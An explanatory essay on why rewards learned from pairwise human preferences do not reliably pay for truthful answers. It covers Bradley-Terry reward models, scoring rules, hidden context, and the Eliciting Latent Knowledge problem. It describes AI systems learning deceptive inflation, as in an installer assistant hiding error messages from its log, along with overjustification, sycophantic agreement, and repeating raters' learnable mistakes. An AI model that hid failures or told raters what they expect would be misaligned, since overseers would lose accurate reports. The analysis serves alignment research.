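# Why rewards built from pairwise human preferences do not reliably pay for truthful answers

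## How preference rewards work and what the incentive test asks

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, after which it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a raw model that was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then drifted to governors, gambling law and the calendar. Developers therefore train such models further. In one important stage, people pick the answer they prefer from two answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with the release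 of ChatGPT in 2022 and remains a standard stage in building conversational models.

The reward in this method is a preference reward because it rises with the chance that someone prefers the answer. Whether it also favors truthful answers is a separate question, and economists have a test for it. They call a payment scheme incentive-compatible if a person earns the most by reporting what they believe. The same test applies to a language model's reward, with the model, called the answerer, in place of the person.

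### From comparisons to a reward

The classic method, which OpenAI described for its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three steps. Developers first show the model about ten thousand questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Next they collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a question with two or more answers and says which is better. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 questions. Some companies also ask how strong the preference is, but they usually keep only which answer the rater preferred.

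Raters do not have to mark answers as true or false in this step. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only clearer, safer, or less wrong than the alternatives. A comparison enters the data even if both answers are false.

The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption about pairwise contests. It puts the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y' at

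P(y preferred to y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

The difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference. If raters choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Gaps also add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula puts A ahead of C by 1.69, a preference rate of about 84%. The gap between A and B is 0.85 whether raters preferred A because its date was correct or because its tone was friendlier.

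In the last step, the answerer writes answers to a fresh set of questions (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the answerer so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing too hard for its score leads to text that scores well but reads badly. To limit this, developers train the answerer to maximize the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answerer's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A large β keeps the answerer close to the starting model.

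Training methods have grown more elaborate since 2022. Direct preference optimization, a popular method, drops the separate reward model and trains the answering model directly on the recorded pairs, but it solves the same optimization problem. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on rewards from programs that check the answer. They still use preference rewards, mainly for the wide range of tasks that have no such checker, such as advice, explanation, summaries, and many questions of fact.

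### When an AI judge takes the rater's place

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore have an AI judge do some or all of the rating.

The judge can compare pairs of answers, as a person would. In a widely copied prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge receives a question and two answers and must consider accuracy along with five other qualities: helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. It then names a winner or a tie. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale use of the idea, a model chooses between two answers using written principles, and its choices train a reward model just as human choices would.

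An AI judge can also score one answer at a time, often against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular question. In one example from Lambert's book, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric has ten criteria, including that there be exactly five artifacts, that each come from a different culture, and that the answer convey intrigue. Only one criterion mentions accuracy, and it also covers clarity and organization. Whether a judge can enforce accuracy depends on the information it has. Some rubrics draw on a reference answer that the developers trust. A reference-free judge has only the question and the answer, so it must supply the facts itself.

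### What the test requires

*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026), which studies how to reward an AI system for its forecasts, states the requirement that the agent should not be able to gain by misrepresenting its private beliefs. A reward is incentive-compatible if, for every belief the agent might hold, the reward it expects given that belief is at least as high for reporting the belief as for any other answer. A reward that favors the truth on ninety-nine questions and a popular error on the hundredth therefore does not meet the requirement. Some failures are small, and *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance, ε, for the most that an agent can gain by departing from its belief, which makes it possible to measure the size of a failure.

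Philosophers dispute whether the word "belief" applies to language models. In this test, it means only the probabilities supported by the answerer's own evidence, which is what it learned in training and what the question contains. An answer is truthful if it reports those probabilities and accurate if it matches the world.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate the two with a football referee who has to rule on offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. On the rare occasion when a linesman errs and the referee follows him, the call is truthful and inaccurate. A second referee has perfect linesmen but is convinced that someone has bribed them, overrules a correct report, and is again truthful and inaccurate, this time through a poor model of the world. (Friedl and colleagues use the words differently, with "honest"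 for a report of one's belief and "truthful" for a report that matches the facts.)

The distinction matters because developers cannot reward truthfulness directly, since they have no dependable way to check what a model believes. They can sometimes reward accuracy, though, and that is enough to encourage truthfulness. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the first referee earns one point for each correct one. Following the linesmen earns 0.99 points a call on average, and contradicting them earns 0.01. The referee does best by reporting his honest view, even though he will sometimes be wrong. If a vote among the home supporters replaces the video review, the referee's beliefs about offside stay the same, but the call the crowd will like now earns the most points.

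### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for a stated probability once the outcome is known. The forecaster's expected reward is highest when they state the probability they actually hold. The best-known example is the rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. In a convenient form, the reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

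Take an answerer that believes a claim with probability 0.7.

| Stated probability | Payment if the claim is true | Payment if it is false | Average payment at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Stating 0.7 earns the most. In general, the average reward falls below its maximum by the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities, so only stating the believed probability earns the maximum. Overstating by 0.3 lowers the average by 0.09, and understating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.04. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that plain accuracy lacks this property in its strict form. If the reward is one point whenever the option rated likelier turns out right, then stating 0.51, 0.7 or 1 earns the same 0.7 on average,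 and the answerer loses nothing by claiming certainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the Brier score to language models by subtracting a penalty for misplaced confidence from a reward for correct answers. It proves that the expected reward peaks at the true chance of being right if and only if the penalty is a proper scoring rule.

All of this requires someone to find out the actual outcome, such as whether it rained, whether the proof was valid, or whether the player was offside. A preference reward uses only the rater's choice, not the outcome.

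In the standard pipeline, developers fit the reward model by maximizing the probability it assigns to the recorded choices, and the logarithm of that probability is itself a proper scoring rule. If raters split 70–30 on a pair, the score is highest on average when the gap between the two answers' rewards is 0.85; a larger gap would lose more on the 30% than it gained on the 70%. Training therefore favors accurate forecasts, but they are forecasts of which answer a rater will pick. That forecast then becomes the answerer's reward, which may discourage it from expressing doubt, since raters may prefer confident prose.

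### Honest raters are a different problem

Most research that applies mechanism design (the branch of economics that builds rules for self-interested participants) to human feedback concerns the people who give it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes labelers who may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and places mechanism design before reward model training. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who misstate their preferences to pull the finished model their way. They show that a single such labeler can ruin the result under an existing method. They also show that, with k labelers, any method that entirely removes the incentive to misstate preferences can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable benefit to the group. Manyika, Wooldridge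 and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, also consider labelers' effort, because a bored annotator who clicks at random corrupts the data too.

Others doubt that people always have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a response on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

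Solving these difficulties would still leave open whether the answerer has an incentive to be truthful. A careful rater with stable preferences and no agenda might sincerely think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Given one answer that says so and one that denies it, this rater would honestly prefer the first, and the answerer that knew better would lose the comparison. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) is among the works that apply the test to the answering models instead, using a scheme that derives a model's reward from other models' answers.

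### Why the test matters for a model that does not seek reward

The incentive test is informative even if a language model doesn't want anything, because the reward acts on the model through training. The central equation of the learning algorithms takes the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make an answer more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good that answer was, typically its score relative to the average. If the number is positive, the answer becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Training therefore shifts the model toward higher-scoring answers even if the model has never represented the idea of a reward.

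How far it shifts depends on the optimization pressure. If training reaches the exact optimum of score minus penalty, the odds of one answer against another equal their odds in the starting model multiplied by exp(gap/β). With a score gap of 0.85 and β of 1, two answers that began at even odds end at 70–30. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,800 and the lower-scoring answer almost disappears. The penalty can also protect a truthful answer. If a higher-scoring falsehood began at odds of one in a thousand, then at β of 1 it ends at only about one in 430.

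So the ranking of rewards shows which direction training pushes the model, but does not by itself establish where the model ends up. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proves that its own reward gives truthful answers a higher reward than sycophantic ones, which agree with a view the user has stated even when it is false. It also notes that the proof does not establish where the optimization converges.

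Developers also cannot tell what incentive a reward creates from how well it agrees with human ratings, which is the usual measure of its quality. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, treat that agreement and resistance to gaming as separate properties. In their experiments, AI judges had the highest correlation with human ratings of all the methods, but rewrites that added no information could raise the judges' scores. Agreement is an average over a sample of rated answers, whereas training pushes a model toward the answers that score highest, which may be ones that nobody rated.

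## Which answer a preference reward pays most

The first step in the test is to find the answer that earns the highest reward. Which answer that is depends on the information that the answerer, the rater and the reward model each have.

The answerer has its training and the question, and may also have web pages it opened and the output of programs it ran. The rater has the question, the two answers, some prior beliefs, and the results of any checks they had time to make. The reward model has only the text of the question and the answer, plus general knowledge from its training. Its training data includes which answer the rater chose, but not what the rater looked up before choosing.

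The model often knows more than the person rating its answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT reading web pages that its user never sees. The user can still give the answer a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train on that feedback.

A fact can raise the reward of a truthful answer only if it influenced the raters' choices and the reward model can detect it, and either condition can fail.

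### When the rater sees the same thing either way

Suppose someone asks for the age of a village church, which dates from either the 1740s or the 1840s. The answerer has read the parish history. The rater has never heard of the village and finds nothing about it online, but thinks of village churches as old and picks "1740s" 60% of the time. If the reward is the chance of winning the comparison, it looks like this:

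| | Reward for "1740s" | Reward for "1840s" |
|---|---|---|
| The church dates from the 1740s | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The church dates from the 1840s | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two rows are identical because nothing the rater sees depends on the church's real age. An incentive-compatible reward would have to favor "1740s" in the top row and "1840s" in the bottom one.

The argument holds for any question with two possible answers, A and B, of which exactly one is true. Suppose that, whichever texts the answerer writes, the rater's information has the same probability distribution when A is true as when B is true. The rater's choice depends only on that information and perhaps on chance. Answer A therefore has the same expected reward in both cases, u(A), and answer B likewise has a single expected reward, u(B). An answerer that believes A with probability q expects to earn

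q × u(A) + (1 − q) × u(A) = u(A)

by saying A. The belief q drops out. If u(A) is larger than u(B), saying A pays best even for an answerer that is 99% sure of B. If the two are equal, a falsehood earns as much as the truth. In neither case does the reward favor the truthful answer both when A is true and when B is true.

The proof holds even if the rater is careful and unbiased. Spending an hour on the question helps only if the rater finds evidence that depends on which answer is true. Similarly, a more detailed answer helps only if the rater can check some of the details, because the answerer can write the same details whether or not they are true.

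A better rule for choosing between answers would not make training favor the best one, as Lang and colleagues show with an agent that has three possible actions, a, b and c. Action c is the best, although it sometimes produces the outcome of a instead of its own. The outcomes of b and c look the same to the rater, so whatever rule the rater uses, any reward learned from the rater's choices must score those outcomes equally. If that shared score is higher than the score of a, training selects b, because b produces the higher-scoring outcome every time and c does not. If it is lower, training selects a.

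### The reward model as a second filter

Now suppose an electronics shop is training an assistant, and customers ask whether a product comes with a charger. Raters check the catalogue and always pick the correct answer. The reward model has no access to the catalogue and can't distinguish the products from the wording alone. If 70% of the products include a charger, raters choose "yes" 70% of the time, and the reward model learns to score "yes" 0.85 higher than "no".

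That gap applies to all of these questions, including the 30% on which every rater would choose "no". If "no" scores zero, an answerer that has learned the catalogue and always tells the truth scores 0.59 on average, while one that always says "yes" scores 0.85. The reward therefore favors a false answer on 30% of the questions, even though the raters were informed and honest.

How much truthfulness is lost depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. Suppose a product comes without a charger, and the starting model correctly answers "no" 95% of the time when asked whether one is included. If training reaches the exact optimum, the model answers "no" 89% of the time with a penalty weight β of 1, but only 0.4% of the time with β at 0.1.

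Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects the rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. The catalogue is one example, and others are the rater's identity and the instructions the rater was following. The reward model can only learn choice probabilities averaged over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by how often they win on average against the alternatives. The Borda count, an old voting rule, gives the same ranking.

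With more than two possible answers, that ranking can even favor the answer that is least often true. Suppose customers ask how many ports their device has, and the reward model again cannot tell the products apart. The correct number is two for 40% of customers, three for 25% and four for 35%. Raters know the correct number and prefer it. Between two wrong answers, they prefer the closer one, or choose at random if the two are equally close. "Three" then wins 62.5% of its comparisons on average, against about 46% for "two" and 41% for "four". The reward model scores "three" highest because it is never off by more than one, although it is correct for only a quarter of customers.

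A reward model built from a strong language model has learned many facts, so it may be able to separate true from false answers about, say, the capital of Australia. The reward is least reliable for facts that are recent, private or obscure, which are often the ones a user needs to ask about.

### Training for how things look

Lang and colleagues developed the formal theory of what preference training does when raters lack information. They consider an agent that carries out a task while the rater sees only part of what happens, such as a log file. Call the full sequence of events s and the part that the rater sees o(s). Each sequence has a true value G(s), which is how much the rater would value it if they knew everything. Since they do not, they form beliefs about what might have happened. B(s' | o) is the probability they give to the sequence s' after seeing o. They judge what they saw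 by its expected value under those beliefs:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s' | o(s)) × G(s'), summed over all sequences s'.

The rater then chooses between two sequences according to the Bradley-Terry model, with these expected values as the scores. The developers fit a reward model in the usual way, as if the rater had seen everything. The log-odds of each choice equal the difference in G_obs between the two sequences, so with enough comparisons the reward model recovers G_obs up to a constant that doesn't affect any decision. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which explores ways to correct the learned reward for raters' beliefs, reaches the same conclusion about the uncorrected method.

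A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions in each situation. Developers want to maximize J, the average true value of the sequences that a policy produces. Training on the learned reward instead maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the agent's conduct looks to the rater. J and J_obs would match if the rater were a perfect reasoner who already knew the agent's exact policy, but real raters don't know it. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, because the reward implicit in its training is also G_obs.

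The church question is a simple case of this theory. Here s is the true date together with the answer, and o(s) is the answer alone. Because the rater sees only the answer, the same answer gets the same G_obs whatever the true date is.

Lang and colleagues next measure how far appearances depart from the truth. If a sequence looks better than it is, its overestimation error is the difference G_obs − G, and its underestimation error is zero. If it looks worse than it is, its underestimation error is G − G_obs, and its overestimation error is zero. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives the policy's two average errors. They use these to define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

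- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and it looks better (its J_obs is higher).
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and it is truly worse (its J is lower).

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can take time needed for other work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of it, but they have no time left to plan.

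The main theorem assumes that each sequence of events always looks the same to the rater. It compares the policy that training selects, which is best in appearance but not in truth, with a policy that is best in truth but not in appearance. The selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one. To prove this, note that for every sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return, G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy, this difference is J_obs − J. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its average overestimation error must therefore be larger (deceptive inflation), its average underestimation error must be smaller (overjustification), or both.

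*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to language-model agents whose evaluators look mainly at the final outcome. It restates the result as an inequality about evaluation error, which is how much better a policy looks than it is. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true values. For example, if the policy is 3 points worse, its evaluation error must be at least 3 points higher.

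The theorem implies that training rewards a policy for looking good to the rater, whether or not the policy is deceptive. Lang and colleagues also construct cases in which the policy that looks best is the best, even though the rater overrates it. In another of their examples, the best of four actions looks just like the worst one, so the rater gives it a poor rating and it loses. By the same reasoning, a true answer can lose because it resembles a common error.

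### The hidden error message

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card. The rater sees only the log. The assistant can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards any error messages. The log then still shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

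Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r points, here 1, because the rater dislikes it. The total is therefore 11 points for a complete success, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden failure.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If the rater considers these equally likely, they will value the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it raises the rater's estimate by 2 points even though the true value falls by 1.

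The table compares the assistant's three strategies after it has installed the drivers. The trusting rater is the one just described, and in that rater's case CUDA installs successfully half the time. The suspicious rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, and in this second case CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time.

| Strategy | True value (trusting rater) | Apparent value (trusting rater) | True value (suspicious rater) | Apparent value (suspicious rater) |
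|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, the best strategy is to install CUDA with errors visible, but hiding the errors looks better by one point, so training selects that instead. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. In general, hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever the rater thinks the probability that a silent log hides a failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before training stopped favoring hiding errors.

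The suspicious rater is above that threshold, and training still selects the wrong strategy. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But if it stops, the log doesn't mention CUDA, and this rater assumes that a failure was hidden. The assistant therefore looks best if it attempts the installation and leaves any error visible. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers true value by 3.5 points.

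As long as CUDA has some chance of installing, attempting the installation with errors hidden looks better on average than stopping, however suspicious a silent log looks. Stopping always produces a silent log, while the attempt produces either the same log or a visible success.

A second example has the same structure, but silence in the log has the opposite meaning. The assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally adds nothing to the log. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, the assistant learns in training to skip NumPy and still be credited with installing it. If the rater is only 10% sure, the assistant learns to print a long report that the rater would prefer not to read.

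Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices and then computing the best policy for each learned reward. In the CUDA example, the assistant switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the predictions in all but four of the settings tested. These experiments confirm the algebra in very small environments, but they do not measure how often real raters face such logs or how closely real people follow the assumed choice rule. Lang and colleagues consider the rule unrealistic but optimistic, and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

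Their analysis also leaves out an important feature of conversation, which is that a language model writes much of what its rater sees. In their model, what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on what the agent chooses to report about it. They imagine a system that manages someone's savings and assures the owner that the savings are growing while they shrink.

### Reporting what one knows or what a human would conclude

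Three years before this theory, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* whether human feedback could teach a model to report facts that humans cannot see. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted videos look good. A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond.

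To predict the video correctly in such a case, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, so a natural remedy is to ask it whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions using the AI's internal state. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard ones.

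Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator translates what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts them using two situations with identical video. The diamond is safe in the first, but in the second a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the direct translator answers yes in the first situation and no in the second, while the human simulator answers yes in both.

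Feedback from that person cannot favor the direct translator. The person judges answers from the video and the plan, and the human simulator reproduces those judgments by construction. On the simple cases, where people are right, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. If the person makes a mistake in training, the human simulator repeats it and earns the reward, while the direct translator contradicts it and does not. More comparisons from the same person cannot change this, because they reward agreement with the same judgments.

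Using better-informed people would not fully solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider taking the training answers from someone who planned the tampering and so knows what happened. This would catch a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible from everything humans understand, because that reporter would also detect any tampering a human could plan. It would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

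Rewarding a reporter for giving different answers when the same video could have different causes does not work either. The Alignment Research Center received several such proposals in a contest. It objected that a reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. The reporter's answers would then vary, but not according to which story was true.

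Friedl and colleagues formalized the distinction in theorems that separate an evaluator's random mistakes from mistakes the answerer can learn to predict. Random mistakes need not remove the incentive to answer truthfully. If a rater marks a random 20% of answers wrongly, the answer that the answerer believes is still more likely to be approved. A mistake is learnable if the answerer's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. If training includes learnable mistakes, an answerer can earn the highest possible reward only by giving the evaluator's answer instead of its own on those questions.

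Their other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other questions. Their example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the labels fit both a model that predicts whether the code works and one that predicts what the engineer would say. These models give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If nothing else in the training method favors one of them, training may produce either. The reward passed the incentive test on every training question, but the test does not determine how the model behaves on unscored questions.

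The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a network would learn the direct translator, because it already represents what is happening and putting that into words might be the most natural way for it to answer, but they found no argument that guarantees this.

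## What a rater must know for the truth to pay best

A preference reward cannot favor the truth about the village church, because nothing the rater sees depends on the church's age. A better-informed rater would help, but how much the rater must know is less obvious. A rater who is right on 90% of questions may reward the falsehood on the rest, while one who is right on only 70% may make the truth the highest-rewarded answer every time.

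Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, exactly one of which is true. The answerer gives one, the rater compares it with the other, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Assume that the reward model reproduces the rater's choices perfectly. Everything then depends on two numbers: t, the chance that A wins if A is true, and f, the chance that A wins if A is false. An answerer that believes A with probability q expects to earn

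q × t + (1 − q) × f

by saying A, and 1 minus that amount by saying B. If the answerer is certain, the truth pays best as long as t is above one half and f is below it. The full test also covers answerers that are unsure. For the likelier answer to pay best at every q, the two answers must earn the same at q = 0.5, so t and f must add up to 1, with t the larger. For the church, both were 0.6.

### A rater who knows the answer

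If the rater knows which answer is true and always picks it, t is 1 and f is 0. The average reward is then q for saying A and 1 − q for saying B, so the answerer does best by giving the answer it considers more likely to be true.

The rater must also give truth more weight than the qualities that favor a false answer. Suppose a user asks whether a manuscript is ready to send to publishers. The rater can see that it isn't, but likes encouraging answers. If being true adds 2 to an answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model and being encouraging adds 3, the rater will prefer "yes" to "no" 73% of the time, despite knowing that "yes" is false.

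Qualities that both answers can share do not cause this problem. If the answerer can write "yes" and "no" equally politely, politeness cancels out, and the rater chooses the true answer 88% of the time on a question where nothing else matters. The rater is more likely to choose the false answer only when it has some appeal that the true answer cannot match. Bad news is therefore at a disadvantage, even when the rater knows it is correct.

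### Evidence that can change the rater's choice

Few raters know the answer outright. More often they start with an opinion and then find some evidence, such as a search result or their own calculation. Suppose this evidence points to the true answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and nothing the answerer writes can affect it.

One rater starts with a probability of 0.6 for A, or odds of 6 to 4. If the evidence points to B, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 3/7, giving 18 to 28, or a probability of 0.39, so the rater picks B. If the evidence points to A, the probability rises to 0.78 and the rater picks A. A second rater starts at 0.9. Evidence for B turns odds of 9 to 1 into 27 to 7, which still leaves a probability of 0.79 for A.

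| Rater's prior for A | Belief in A after evidence for A | Belief in A after evidence for B | A wins if true (t) | A wins if false (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |

With the first rater, t and f add up to 1, and the answerer always does best by giving the answer it thinks is more likely. The rater's mistakes reduce the advantage of telling the truth but don't reverse it. An answerer that is certain earns 0.7 by telling the truth and 0.3 by lying. The second rater always chooses A, so the answerer's belief makes no difference to which answer is rewarded. In general, a rater who leans toward A will switch to B only if the probability that the evidence is right is higher than the rater's prior probability for A.

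The second rater's confidence may be justified. Suppose A is true on 90% of the questions about which the rater feels this sure. Always picking A is then sensible, because it makes the rater right 90% of the time, and following the evidence would reduce that to 70%. But on the other 10% of questions, the false answer always wins, and an answerer that knows the truth loses by giving it. The first rater is right only 70% of the time, but gives the true answer the higher expected reward on every question.

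For the true answer to earn the higher reward, the rater's choice therefore has to depend on which answer is true, so that A would probably win if A were true and B would probably win if B were true. A developer could find that raters are 90% accurate on a random sample of questions and still not know whether they meet this condition. The failures occur where raters are confident in a wrong opinion, and a language model's training data will often contain both the popular error and its correction.

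More evidence of the same quality helps the rater only slowly. The rater who starts at 0.9 switches to B only if at least three more pieces of evidence favor B than favor A. If B is true, that happens 34% of the time with three independent pieces and 53% of the time with five. Five pieces are just enough to give an answerer that is certain of B a higher expected reward for saying B. An answerer that is 90% sure of B still gets a slightly higher expected reward for saying A, because t is 0.97 and f is 0.47.

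These figures assume that the rater always picks the answer that seems more likely to be true. If raters instead pick each answer with a probability equal to their belief that it is true, a false A wins 84% of the time with the rater who starts at 0.9. Even with the rater who starts at 0.6, it wins 50.7% of the time, so the true answer now loses slightly more often than it wins. These raters need even stronger evidence for the true answer to win more often.

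A rater could fix the incentive by ignoring the prior and choosing on the new evidence alone. The rater with the 0.9 prior would then be right less often, but truthful answers would earn the highest reward on every question. A rater asked only to pick the better answer has no reason to do this, because using the prior makes the choice more likely to be correct.

### Why a rational reader favors agreement

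*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that such failures can occur without vanity or closed minds. In its economic model of the news, readers want only the truth and outlets want only profit, yet outlets slant their reports toward what readers already believe.

An outlet reports on a question with two possible answers, L and R, and readers initially believe R with probability θ. High-quality outlets always know the truth and report it. Ordinary outlets receive information that is right with probability π, and they can report the opposite of what it indicates. Readers cannot tell the two kinds apart. After each report, readers revise their opinion of the outlet, and a better opinion raises the outlet's future profits.

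Let θ be 0.7 and π be 0.8, and let half of all outlets be high-quality. Suppose at first that ordinary outlets report honestly. Readers expect a high-quality outlet to report R 70% of the time, because they think R is true with that probability. They expect an ordinary outlet to report R only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because it is wrong 20% of the time. A report of R therefore raises the probability that the outlet is high-quality from 50% to 53%, while a report of L lowers it to 44%.

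Readers who see a report of L believe it, raising their probability for L from 30% to 79%, but they still think less of the outlet. This failure differs from that of the rater with a prior of 0.9, whom the evidence never persuaded.

An ordinary outlet whose information points to L can therefore improve its reputation by reporting R. If readers never learn the truth, then in the most informative equilibrium the outlet misreports this share of the information that contradicts readers' beliefs:

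(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π).

With the numbers above, the share is 21%. At that share, ordinary outlets report R as often as high-quality ones, so readers can no longer learn anything about an outlet's quality from its report. If readers lean more strongly toward R, with θ at 0.75, the share rises to 29%. If θ stays at 0.7 and ordinary outlets have better information, with π at 0.9, the share falls to 12%.

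Independent evidence weakens the incentive to misreport. Suppose readers sometimes learn the truth after reading the report. An outlet whose report turns out to be false cannot be high-quality, so its reputation drops to zero. If profit is proportional to reputation and the outlet starts with the same beliefs as its readers, honesty is most profitable in this example when readers learn the truth at least 38% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that there is always such a threshold below 100%, and that misreporting declines as the chance of readers learning the truth rises toward it. They point out that local sports columnists, whose forecasts readers can soon check, do not excessively favor the local team.

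Lord, Ross and Lepper found in 1979 that people judged studies of the death penalty to be more convincing and better done when the results matched their own views. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that someone who only updated their opinion of each study by Bayes' rule would show the same pattern, although psychologists often cite it as evidence of a taste for confirmation. People may well have such a taste, but choosing raters without it would not remove the reward for agreement.

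A user who rates a chat assistant for seeming knowledgeable makes the same inference as these readers. But readers in the news-market model know how often outlets slant their reports and discount agreeable news accordingly, which limits misreporting to 21%. A fixed reward model in preference training makes no such adjustment. If it learned its scores while answers were still honest, agreeable answers keep their advantage however often the answerer agrees.

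### An answerer that cannot tell what the rater thinks

A rater's opinion can steer an answerer only if the answerer can predict it. Suppose raters have no evidence and choose by prior opinion alone, but are right 70% of the time, and the answerer can predict their opinions only from its own view of the truth. For the answerer, t is then 0.7 and f is 0.3, just as if the raters had followed evidence that was right 70% of the time, so truthful answers earn the most reward.

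The raters must still be right more than half the time, because if they were right exactly half the time, both answers would earn 0.5. The incentive to answer truthfully also lasts only while the answerer can't tell which questions raters get wrong. Once it can, the raters' errors become the learnable mistakes that Friedl and colleagues describe, and the answerer earns more reward by repeating them.

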